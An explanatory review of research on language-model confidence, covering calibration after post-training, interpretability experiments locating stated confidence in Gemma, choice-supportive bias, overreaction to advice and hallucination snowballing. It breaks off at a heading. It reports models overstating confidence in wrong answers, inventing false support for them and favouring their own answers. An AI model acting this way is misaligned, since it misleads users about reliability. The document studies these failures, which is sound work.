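Developers first pretrain a chatbot's model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They then post-train it using examples of good responses and reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they prefer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities, because if a model could predict text better by scaling its higher probabilities up or down, further training would make that change. The paper reproduces OpenAI's figures showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

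Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open models with their pretrained versions. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of token probability by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in a chat format added another 2.7 points to the ECE. The increase varied greatly between models. With both changes, the ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smaller Gemma 3 model and from 0.06 to 0.11 for the larger Llama 3.1 model.

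Kalai and colleagues attribute models' guessing to the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever a model has any chance of being right. With a 10% chance, a guess earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

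They propose a penalty for wrong answers that depends on a confidence threshold *t*, which the instructions would state. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose chance of being right is *p* then expects to gain from answering only if

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p>t.$$

With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and a model that is 70% sure loses 0.2 points on average by answering. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty at this threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

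Rewarding guesses can explain why a model answers "Sydney" when it doesn't know the capital of Australia, but not why it then states 85% confidence, since a grader who looks only at the answer gives the same mark whatever the figure. Some of the pressure to state high confidence may come from reward models, the systems that score responses during reinforcement learning. A 2025 study by Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. Training that rewards calibrated reports can counteract this.

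Both pressures act before a conversation begins. They can make the first confidence figure too high, but they don't explain why a second would be higher.

### Reading out the choice or judging the answer

Neuroscientists debate two main accounts of where confidence comes from in people and animals, and both also apply to language models. On the first-order account, confidence is read from the same signal that produced the choice, which in a language model is the token probability. If "Sydney" was the most probable answer, the model could report that it was only slightly more probable than "Canberra", but it would have no other information with which to recognise "Sydney" as a mistake.

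On a second-order account, the model separately evaluates its finished answer. The evaluation draws on some of the same knowledge but uses it differently, as when someone can't recall a name but knows that the one they just said is wrong. Such a model could answer "Sydney" and then give that answer low confidence.

A second-order evaluation lets a model catch its mistakes. But because it takes place after the choice, it can also be affected by choice-supportive bias, which Kumaran and colleagues note is common in people.

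### A signal that forms before anyone asks

In their March 2026 study, Kumaran and colleagues mainly examined Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave it trivia questions with answers it had produced earlier. A line break followed each answer, then a request to choose one of ten confidence labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and then a colon, after which the model wrote its label. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its computation at the line break can depend on the question and the answer but not on the later request for a rating.

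The researchers tested whether the model computes its confidence at the final colon, where it has to report that confidence, or earlier. At each token, the model holds a long list of numbers, called its activity, and each of its 62 layers updates the list in turn. They changed this activity at one token and one layer at a time, then measured the effect on the label.

The first experiment used steering, which shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The researchers took the 25 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 25 with the lowest, all of them correct, and calculated the difference in average activity between the two groups. On new questions, adding this difference at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. Steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon. It had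 no effect at the token just after the line break.

These results count against the idea that the model computes its confidence only when asked, because then the line break would hold no confidence signal to alter. The direction also can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones, because every answer used to calculate it was right.

Steering shows that an artificial push can change the label, but not that the activity normally present at the line break carries enough information to set it. The researchers tested this with patching, which damages a computation and then restores one piece. They replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which removed the information about the answer, and the model's confidence fell to the lowest label. Restoring the original activity at the line break alone, at layer 25, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at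 the next token alone recovered none. Activity specific to the line break therefore carries information about confidence, though the limited recovery suggests that other routes carry it too.

To test whether the line break holds only a copy of the answer, which the model would evaluate later, the researchers swapped the activity there between questions. Moving it from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered stated confidence, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. The opposite swap raised it. A copied answer would usually be wrong for its new question, so it should have lowered confidence in both cases. The shifts were also larger than those from swaps between questions with similar confidence, which controlled for the disruption that any foreign activity causes.

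A further experiment traced how the signal travels. With a short version of the prompt, preventing the final colon from drawing directly on the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Preventing it from drawing on the line break changed about 21%. With the longer prompt, blocking the link to the line break had no effect, probably because the signal can also pass through the many instruction tokens in between.

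The results favour a second-order account, in which stated confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the answer. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activity at the line break explained another 38%. Interventions at the token just before the answer, where the model selects its first word, left stated confidence unchanged. But stated confidence was no better than token probability at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

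The main findings also held in Qwen 2.5 7B, and most held in Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering. In Magistral, the confidence signal was spread across the line break and the last part of the reasoning, and wiping out the line break alone made no difference.

In all these experiments, the prompt presented the answer as the model's own, so they can't show whether the model would rate the same answer less favourably if it came from someone else.

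### Accepting its own mistakes

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues included answers from another source in an April 2026 follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, and it got 75.5% right. They then showed it each answer again, labelled "Your answer", and asked whether it was correct. The model accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones.

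The model's approval is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. Overall, 75.5% of the answers were right, compared with about 81% of those the model approved. Its rejections were more informative, since more than four in five of the rejected answers were wrong.

Wrong answers with higher stated confidence at the start were more likely to pass the check. Stated confidence predicted acceptance with an AUROC of about 0.7, while token probability was close to chance. When then asked for a final answer, the model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected but only 27% of those it had accepted, so high stated confidence helped identify the mistakes the model would keep.

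For 1,929 of the questions, the researchers also showed the model wrong answers written by GPT-4o, called foils. Hard foils were plausible, easy foils were on the right topic but clearly wrong, and unrelated foils came from a different subject. The researchers labeled each foil "The candidate's answer" in the prompt.

| Wrong answer shown | Accepted as correct | Bias towards "yes" (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
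| The model's own | 59% | −1.14 |
| Hard foil | 31% | −0.78 |
| Easy foil | 11% | −0.33 |
| Unrelated foil | 2% | −0.14 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to say "yes". If *H* is the share of right answers the model accepts, *F* is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, the bias is

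$$c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,]$$

A *c* of zero means no bias, and a negative *c* means a bias towards "yes". *H* stayed at 97% or more, so almost all the change in *c* comes from the falling share of wrong answers accepted. The two columns therefore show effectively the same result, so the shrinking bias isn't additional evidence that the model favours its own answers.

In one passage, Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to how hard the answers are to evaluate, but in a figure caption they describe it as specific to answers the model generated. Difficulty clearly matters, because acceptance fell by 29 points between hard and unrelated foils, even though the model generated neither. That drop is about as large as the 28-point drop from the model's own wrong answers to hard foils.

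Even the hard foils were probably easier to reject than the model's own mistakes. Each mistake was the answer the model rated most probable on a question it couldn't answer correctly. Most of the foils were for questions the model had answered correctly, so it could produce the right answer and compare the foil with it.

Suppose the model had originally got three quarters of these questions right, as in the full set. If it accepted 22% of the hard foils on those questions and 59% on the rest, it would accept 31% overall, which is the observed rate. It would then be accepting hard foils on the questions it got wrong as often as it accepts its own mistakes, so difficulty alone could explain the whole difference. To test this, the researchers would have to compare acceptance only on questions the model had got wrong, or show the model the same wrong answer under both labels.

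Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made the second kind of comparison by presenting each option in multiple-choice questions, right or wrong, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The answer was the same in both cases, so its difficulty could not affect the comparison. When the answer appeared as the model's own, average confidence across six models was higher by 16 points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for verbal labels.

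One of the six was Gemma 3 27B, the model in the foil experiment. Its confidence was 16, 32 and 20 points higher on the three measures when an answer was presented as its own. Attribution therefore probably accounts for some of the gap in the foil experiment, but how much is uncertain because the tasks differed and the effect varies between models. For the larger Llama 3.1 model, the stated percentage rose by only 1.5 points.

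### Confidence and the decision to give an answer

If a model's confidence measures only the chance that its answer is right, confidence should predict the model's later decisions about the answer mainly because those decisions also depend on whether the answer is right. Kumaran tested this in June 2026 with eight models, four of which reasoned before answering (Qwen 3 235B appeared in both groups). Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in a separate request. In a third request, the model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know" instead. The first two prompts did not mention this choice.

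Kumaran uses "committing" to an answer to mean giving it to the user. This is narrower than having an answer on record, since the withheld answers were on record too.

For each model and set of questions, Kumaran compared how well stated confidence predicted the decision with how well it predicted correctness:

$$\Delta_{DT}=\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{decision}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the gap averaged 0.16 in favour of the decision. The average gap for token probability, which Kumaran first rescaled using separate questions, was indistinguishable from zero. Among the models that did not reason, token probability also predicted correctness better, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the two forms of stated confidence.

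A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model states 80% confidence for ten answers, of which eight are right, and 40% for ten others, of which four are right. If it follows the sensible rule of withholding only the 40% answers, its confidence predicts the decision to withhold perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Its confidence predicts correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.71, because two of the 80% answers are wrong and four of the 40% answers are right. The gap is therefore about 0.29.

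Kumaran tried to rule out this explanation by removing from stated confidence whatever token probability could predict and testing what was left. In the four models that did not reason, the remainder of the label-based ratings still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median AUROC 0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a component tied to the decision and not to correctness.

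Kumaran's result fits a separate readiness to stand by an answer, but it also fits a single estimate of correctness that contains errors. Suppose the model uses one internal estimate of whether its answer is right both to state its confidence and to decide whether to give the answer. Errors in that estimate will affect both, so they will predict the decision but not correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found.

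Kumaran's measurements inside Gemma 4 31B are compatible with either explanation. A simple classifier used the model's activity just after the answer, before the request to give or withhold it, to predict the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. It predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.68 from activity at the end of the question, so most of the signal appears after the model has answered. The model withheld more answers when Kumaran steered it towards low confidence, along a direction that excluded the part shared with token probability. This shows that activity related to stated confidence can influence the decision, but it doesn't show whether that activity represents readiness or a mistaken estimate.

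On either explanation, a model can state high confidence in a wrong answer even if nothing has happened since to raise that confidence. A model that is likely to keep "Sydney" as its answer will tend to state high confidence in it, and a user who reads 85% as the chance that Sydney is the capital will be misled. Stated confidence still gives some information about correctness, and all the models in the June study withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. But it also partly measures how likely the model is to keep its answer, which need not depend on whether the answer is true.

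None of the three Kumaran studies shows confidence rising over time. They compare answers with higher and lower confidence, or change a model's activity and measure the effect on a single report. The March study collected two ratings for the same answers, one when the model first answered and one when it saw the answer again. The ratings had a correlation of 0.63, but this doesn't show whether confidence rose, because adding ten points to all the second ratings would leave the correlation unchanged. The 2025 experiment by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues on changes of mind, which included a hidden-answer control, could detect such a rise.

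## How seeing its own answer raises a model's confidence

A language model can become much more confident in an answer just by seeing that the answer is its own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues showed this in 2025 by asking a model a question, recording its confidence, and asking again with its first answer either visible or hidden. Seeing the answer raised the confidence of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, by 21 percentage points on average. The model also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer, so its final confidence could be too high or too low.

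*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 under a new title, *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*. According to Huang and Zhang's *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the models in that version include Llama 70B and a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The July 2025 preprint had no Llama model, and its DeepSeek model had only 7 billion parameters. The preprint's main results are for Gemma 3 12B.

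### A question asked twice

In the main task, Gemma chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It answered with a letter, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each option. A second prompt then repeated the question and asked for a final answer. Half the versions of this prompt included Gemma's first answer, and the other half replaced it with "xx".

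The second prompt also described a fictional adviser, another language model trained on the same data, and gave its accuracy as 50% to 100%, in steps of ten. The adviser agreed with Gemma's first answer, chose the other option, or gave an answer that the prompt masked with "xx". The first answer was either shown or hidden. With three kinds of advice and six accuracy levels, this made 36 versions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each. In the baseline, the first answer was hidden and the advice was masked. Gemma therefore received no new information, so any change of answer must come from randomness or from the new wording.

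Confidence here means token probability, adjusted by a method called temperature scaling:

$$c_i=\frac{e^{x_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/\tau}}$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the score the model gives option *i* before it turns scores into probabilities. The temperature *τ* is a constant the researchers chose to minimize the expected calibration error (ECE), and it was 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B. If one option's score is 3.3 points above the other's, its unscaled probability is 96% and its scaled confidence is 73%. On 40,000 separate questions, of which Gemma got 75.6% right, the scaled confidence had an ECE of 0.09.

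Both confidence figures refer to the first choice, even when Gemma switches.

### What changed when the answer was visible

Without advice, Gemma never changed its answer when that answer was visible, and changed it on roughly 12% of questions when it was hidden (an estimate based on the averages for the other conditions). When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 39.2% of the time if it was visible and 85.0% of the time if it was hidden. Across all three advice conditions, the rates were 13.1% with the answer visible and 32.5% with it hidden.

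To judge the confidence figures, the researchers compared them with an ideal observer, a calculation that starts from the model's first confidence and updates it by Bayes' rule. The table gives Gemma's final confidence minus the ideal figure, averaged over all questions, so positive numbers mean overconfidence. (The formula printed in the preprint subtracts in the other direction, but its tables use this one.)

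| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible | Effect of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.001 | +0.210 | +0.209 |
| Agrees | +0.051 | +0.090 | +0.039 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | +0.086 | +0.386 |

Without advice, the model has no new information, so its ideal final confidence equals its initial confidence. The top row therefore shows that confidence stayed level when the answer was hidden and rose by 21 points when it was visible.

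The ideal figure doesn't depend on whether the model can see its answer, so subtracting the first column from the second gives the effect of seeing it. The three effects average 0.21, the same as the researchers' regression estimate. That headline figure combines a large effect under opposing advice with a small one under agreeing advice, where confidence was mostly above 90% and had little room to rise.

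Limited room to rise may also explain why the effect was larger with opposing advice than with none. Multiplying the odds by 6.3 raises a confidence of 75% to 95%, a gain of 20 points, but raises 27% to 70%, a gain of 43. The visible answer could therefore multiply the odds by the same factor in both conditions and still raise Gemma's confidence by more points where the adviser had lowered it.

### How far advice should move confidence

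Suppose the model's first confidence is *p* and the adviser is right with probability *a*. If the adviser picks the other option, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the first answer is right as

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{adviser disagrees})=\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)\,a}$$

If a model is 75% confident and an adviser that is 70% accurate disagrees, an ideal observer's confidence falls to 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.175), or about 0.56. If the same adviser agrees, it rises to 0.525 / (0.525 + 0.075), or 0.875. Disagreement lowers confidence by about 19 points, while agreement raises it by 12.5. A model that reacts more to disagreement isn't necessarily biased, because a confidence of 75% has further to fall than to rise.

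With its first answer hidden, Gemma changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes after opposing advice, and 1.10 times as much after agreeing advice. In the example, the first ratio would lower confidence from 75% to about 27%. The ratio is a rough summary because it becomes very large when the ideal change is small. When the adviser's stated accuracy is 50%, its advice is no better than a coin toss, so the ideal change is zero and the ratio is undefined. The average shortfall of 30 points in the table doesn't have this problem.

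Gemma's changes of mind show the same overreaction. By the formula, the first answer becomes the less likely one only when *p* is smaller than *a*, so a model should switch when the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees exceeds its own confidence. With advisers of 50%, 60% and 70% accuracy, Gemma should have switched at confidences below 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. It actually switched more than half the time at confidences below 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96. When it was 70% confident, it would usually abandon its answer if an adviser described as no better than chance disagreed.

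The researchers also stress how abruptly switching fell off above these thresholds. Part of that steepness comes from how they scaled confidence, though the scaling doesn't move the midpoint of the transition. Gemma chose using unscaled probabilities, so it would pick an option with a scaled confidence of 60% about 79% of the time.

The ideal observer also assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. Gemma had a reason to doubt this, because it was told in the prompt that both had trained on the same dataset. Suppose the model is right on 75% of questions, the adviser on 70%, and both on the same 60%, compared with 52.5% if their mistakes were independent. When they disagree, the model is then right 60% of the time, not 56%. In this example, a model that shares mistakes with its adviser should therefore lower its confidence less after a disagreement, which makes Gemma's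 overreaction look worse.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may teach models to defer to others. They doubt this is the whole explanation, because a generally deferential model should also overreact to agreement, and Gemma hardly did. They did not test models without this training.

### Two biases that can cancel

A model becomes more confident when it can see its own answer, but it also lowers its confidence too much when it receives opposing advice. In the example above, the ideal confidence after disagreement is 56%. Gemma's average error was −30 points with its answer hidden and +9 points with it visible, which would put its confidence at about 26% and 65%. These figures are only illustrative because the actual errors depend on the initial confidence and the adviser's accuracy. Someone who saw only the 65% might conclude that the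 model weighs criticism sensibly but is slightly stubborn, when it has made two large errors that partly cancel out.

In Gemma 3 27B, a larger version of the same model, the cancellation was almost complete. Its error under opposing advice was −0.338 with its answer hidden and +0.007 with it visible. GPT-4o's error barely changed, from −0.312 to −0.250. GPT-4o also switched answers nearly as often when it could see its own, 87.9% of the time with the answer hidden and 83.8% with it visible.

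GPT-4o nevertheless responded strongly to seeing its own answer when it received no advice. It changed its answer on 35.2% of questions when the original was hidden and on 0.7% when it was visible. Its confidence was 15 points below the ideal when the answer was hidden and 14 points above when it was visible. That difference of 29 points compares with 22 for Gemma 3 27B and 21 for Gemma 3 12B. The regression estimate for GPT-4o is only 0.14 because the effect was small whenever the model received advice.

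A before-and-after comparison would show GPT-4o's confidence rising only 14 points, because the second prompt lowers its confidence when it can't see its answer. The researchers gave GPT-4o harder questions, with the two latitudes closer together, to bring its accuracy down to 77.9%.

OpenAI's o1-preview changed its mind 42.6% of the time with its answer hidden and 18.1% with it visible. The researchers couldn't measure its confidence because its internal scores were not available, and they tested only 150 questions per version. The small DeepSeek model changed its mind more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when it disagreed (33.7%), so it apparently couldn't use the advice.

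### Why the model's own answer carries weight

Gemma doesn't keep a visible answer just because it blindly copies text from its prompt. The researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time but changed its own right answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was still processing the question.

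Models may still have a weaker tendency to repeat an answer they see. Gemma kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, although an adviser supported it in some of those cases. The question was also very easy. On a hard question about latitude, the model has less knowledge to counter the influence of an answer in its prompt, which may be one reason models often fail to correct their own mistakes.

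In the second test, the researchers asked whether models trust text in their context more than knowledge stored during training. They invented 400 cities, listed them with their latitudes in the prompt, and asked about those, so that the facts and the earlier answer were both in the context. Gemma's accuracy was 76.0%, about the same as before. It changed its answer 17.2% of the time with its earlier answer visible and 33.2% with it hidden. This gap was 16 points, compared with 19 in the main experiment, so most of the effect remained. The preprint's main text reports no significant difference between the two effects, but a figure caption describes the effect with invented cities as significantly lower.

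In the third test, the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model of similar size and unknown accuracy. This removed the effect. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, but the difference was not significant.

This result makes it hard to defend the original rise as a sensible use of evidence. If a model's first answer is useful information because each reading of a question is noisy, then another model's answer should count at least as much. The other answer may reflect different knowledge, while the model's own answer comes from the same knowledge it is about to use again. Yet Gemma gave weight only to its own answer. However, the test measured whether Gemma changed its answer, not how confident it was, and it also altered other wording in the prompt, including the names of the two outside models.

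Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, looked inside 22 open models for the trace that an answer leaves. Armstrong placed "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn as its reply to a question such as "Is chess a sport?", then asked a different question about chess. The effect of the first answer is

$$\kappa=\ell(\text{second question}\mid\text{Yes})-\ell(\text{second question}\mid\text{No})$$

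where *ℓ* is the logarithm of the odds that the model says yes. The two conversations differ by a single token, so that token must cause any difference in the second answer. Armstrong found that it shifts the model's activity in a direction that is largely shared between topics. Removing this direction left at most 17% of the effect in any model, while removing a random direction left at least 75% in the models trained to follow instructions.

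A similar trace might explain why seeing an answer raises confidence in it, but Armstrong did not measure confidence in the first answer or test the effect of attributing that answer to another source. In one model, changing the system prompt (the text that sets up the conversation) reversed how later computation used the trace. The same visible answer can therefore have different effects under different instructions, which could help explain the attribution result.

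### The same bias in people

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues call the effect a choice-supportive bias and compare it with several findings in psychology. In 2007, Mehrdad Jazayeri and Anthony Movshon had people make a two-way choice about the direction a field of dots was moving, then estimate the exact direction. The estimates were heavily biased towards the choice. In 2009, Tali Sharot and colleagues found that after people chose between two attractive options, they valued the chosen one more and the rejected one less.

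Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli explained the first result as a drive for self-consistency. A person who thinks there is a 75% chance that the dots are moving to the right of a line chooses "right", then estimates the direction as though "right" were certain. This ignores the 25% chance of being wrong, but the person no longer has to keep track of every possibility and avoids contradicting the earlier choice. A model that treated its own answer this way would go from 75% confidence to 100%, and Gemma's average rise of 21 points is most of that 25-point increase.

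Another explanation is that people may use their own choices as stand-ins for the evidence that led to them. That is reasonable when the dots have disappeared and they remember only their choice. It is less justified for Gemma, which still has the question in its context and can draw on the same stored knowledge.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues interpret their own results similarly, suggesting that a model implicitly assumes it must have been confident in an answer because otherwise it would have produced a different one. This reasoning supports less confidence than it seems to, because a model with two options can choose one that it considers only slightly more likely. In their experiment, the researchers had also put the answers in the models' turns, so the models had not chosen them.

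People show a similar pattern, but the human studies don't establish that the cause is the same. The dot experiment tested perception, and Sharot's tested preferences. Experimenters can't make a person forget a choice while leaving everything else unchanged, so these studies lack the comparison that makes the Gemma result convincing.

### Whether wrong answers gain confidence

The preprint and its supplement pool right and wrong answers, so the whole rise in confidence could in principle come from right answers. In that case, seeing its own answer would make the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

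The calibration figures make that unlikely. If a model is well calibrated, its Brier score divided by its share of wrong answers equals its average confidence in those answers. Gemma's Brier score on the 40,000 calibration questions was 0.15 and it got 24.4% of them wrong, so its average confidence would be about 61% in wrong answers and 80% in right ones. Confidence in right answers could then rise by at most 20 points on average, which would add 15 points to the overall average. For the overall average to rise by 21 points, confidence in wrong answers would have to rise by at least 25 points on average, to 86% or higher.

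This is an estimate that assumes good calibration. With an ECE of 0.09, Gemma's first confidence could have averaged well below its accuracy, and its confidence in right answers would then have had more room to rise.

Seeing its own first answers also raised Gemma 3 12B's confidence on a second dataset, four-option factual questions from a test called SimpleQA, even though only 40.5% of those answers were right. In the researchers' statistical model, the effect was about 1.4 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise a confidence of 75% to 92% if nothing else changed. The same statistical model, without refitting, also closely predicted Gemma's confidence on multiple-choice mathematics problems.

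Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on wrong answers. They compared models' confidence in identical answers presented as the model's own or as the user's. They presented all four options for every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. Confidence was generally higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, whether it was right or wrong. In one group of wrong answers, models' confidence was almost zero when the answer appeared as the user's and up to 60% when it appeared as their own.

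The models' confidence ratings for the four options also added up to more than 100%, even though only one option could be right. Depending on the measure, the total was between 135% and 243% for the user's answers and between 198% and 315% for the model's own. But most of these wrong answers were options the models would not have chosen. A model's real mistakes probably start at higher confidence, which leaves less room for a rise.

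### Stated confidence and newer models

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues measured token probability, so their experiment doesn't show that a model would state higher confidence if asked. The two measures can move in opposite directions, and Kumaran found that stated confidence predicted correctness less well than token probability in models that did not reason first.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues collected stated confidence and included a more recent model, GPT-5.2. When an answer appeared as GPT-5.2's own, the model's stated percentage was 11 points higher than when the same answer appeared under another source. Its rating in words was 22 points higher and its P(True) 8 points higher. Their six open models also showed the effect on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and factual questions without listed options, with average increases between 8 and 20 points. Unlike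 the Gemma experiment, these comparisons don't measure how confidence changes from before an answer to after it.

Newer models' answers seem to depend less on who a position is attributed to. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models moral dilemmas with a scale of seven answers, then told each model that an answer it had not favoured was its own previous answer, the user's or another AI's. They counted how often that answer became more probable than the model's original favourite. For GPT-4o, this happened 91% of the time when the answer was attributed to the model itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. The gap between attribution to the model itself and to another AI was only 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4, and the largest gap among the newer models was 27 points, for Qwen-3.7-Max.

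Much of the effect came from the word "your". In a smaller test, GPT-4o adopted the planted position 80.6% of the time after "Note that your previous answer was", and 13.3% of the time without "your". GPT-5.4, however, responded about equally to every wording.

GPT-5.4's small gap is consistent with the result for GPT-5.2. Wang and Koch counted only cases where the planted position overtook the model's favourite, so they would have missed smaller rises in confidence in the planted position. They also described a previous answer that appeared nowhere in the conversation, and newer models may be better at ignoring such claims. The experiment used moral dilemmas, which have no agreed answers, so it can't show whether the remaining effect makes models less accurate.

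A visible answer still influences the most recent models' decisions. Huang and Zhang tested eleven models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, mainly by asking whether the narrator's action in a short story was wrong. They asked each question 21 times in separate conversations to measure how often a model gave each answer. They then placed an answer in the model's turn, asked again without objecting to it, and compared how often the model changed that answer with the rate expected if it had answered afresh.

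Suppose a model answers "wrong" in 15 of 21 conversations and "acceptable" in six. If "acceptable" is then recorded as its earlier answer but doesn't influence it, the model should switch to "wrong" about 71% of the time. Nine models with the full set of tests switched away from such minority answers at 53% of the expected rate, which would be about 38% here. When the recorded answer included reasons, they switched at 37% to 40% of the expected rate, or 26% to 29% here.

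Huang and Zhang's experiment is similar to the Gemma experiment's comparison between visible and hidden answers, and it shows that models released in 2026 still tend to keep an answer that is on record. However, it measures the models' verdicts, not their confidence. Huang and Zhang also did not attribute the recorded answer to anyone else, so a general tendency to stick with text already in the conversation could explain the result equally well as attachment to the model's own choice.

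## How a wrong answer leads a model to invent support for it

After giving a wrong answer, a language model often justifies it with false claims, including some it rejects when asked about them separately. Researchers call this hallucination snowballing, where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In the experiments on visible answers, the model's context held little more than the answer. Once a model explains its answer, its context also holds the reasons it made up. Those reasons might make the model more confident in the answer, but no study has measured this directly.

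### Answering first and explaining afterwards

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press et al., 2023) introduced the term "hallucination snowballing" after tests on GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. In the paper's main example, a user asks whether 9677 is prime, and GPT-4 says it isn't, because 13 × 745 = 9677. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly says 13 is not a factor of 9677.

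"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" attributes the false factors to the order in which the model writes. When asked yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 began 95.7% of its responses with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT began 98.4% that way. But checking whether a large number is prime takes many steps, and a model does only a limited amount of computation before each token. Unless some standard conjectures in computer science are false, models of this kind can't solve large problems of this type within a single token, so the first word is partly a guess. If that word is "No", it stays in the context, and the model computes every later token from text that includes it. An explanation of why a number isn't prime normally gives its factors, so the model writes factors even when there are none.

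To test this, researchers wrote three sets of 500 questions. All the questions in a set had the same right answer, so that a wrong answer would need a specific false claim to support it, such as a factorization, a senator's name or a flight. Whenever either model answered wrongly, it justified its answer. The researchers then extracted the false claim and asked the same model about it in a new session.

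| Question | Right answer | ChatGPT wrong | GPT-4 wrong | False support ChatGPT rejected | False support GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Yes | 67.8% | 74.8% | 36.9% | 92.5% |
| Did any senator from this state attend this college? | No | 30.6% | 87.0% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| Do these flights connect two cities? | No | 82.0% | 88.4% | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| Average | | 60.1% | 83.4% | 67.4% | 87.0% |

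The error rates are a poor guide to how often the models would be wrong on ordinary questions, because the researchers used only primes. Only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so "not prime" is a good guess for a number picked at random from that range, but it was wrong for every number in the test.

### Whether the models knew better

Zhang, Press and colleagues infer from the rejections that many of the false claims don't come from missing knowledge. But every claim they extracted was false, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored perfectly. To rule this out, they would have needed to ask about true claims too, such as that 9685 is divisible by 13, and count how often the models wrongly rejected them, but they don't report doing so.

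Zhang, Press and colleagues report in the 2024 version of their paper that, in a March 2024 rerun, the newer version of GPT-3.5 rejected 99.4% of its false factors, compared with 36.9% the year before. It also answered "no" more often when asked whether a number was prime, 94.6% of the time instead of 67.8%, and that answer was always wrong. The model may have become better at arithmetic, but a stronger habit of saying "no" to questions about numbers would explain both changes.

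ChatGPT accepted most of its false factors in 2023, so the original results don't fit a habit of rejecting everything. In one printed example, GPT-4 correctly confirmed that John P. Hale had represented New Hampshire in the Senate and rejected its own claim that he had attended the University of Pennsylvania. A few examples don't show how often models reject true claims, though. The study establishes that models make claims in their explanations that they reject elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence that they had the right knowledge all along.

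Zhang, Press and colleagues did not measure the models' confidence. They did not ask the models to state it, and they had no access to the token probabilities of GPT-4 or ChatGPT.

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to mistakes within longer reasoning. Hu and colleagues gave 2,500 problems to two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. When the final answer was wrong, a much larger model located the faulty step and, if the error was factual, rewrote the fact as a separate question. The small model answered nearly 70% of these questions correctly, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that the surrounding reasoning had misled it.

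That figure probably overstates the influence of context, because the researchers picked out errors and then gave the model a second try. Suppose a model gets a certain fact right 80% of the time, regardless of context. It would still correct 80% of its errors on the second try. Asking the question again within the original reasoning would show how many of the errors disappear by chance.

### What reasoning first changes

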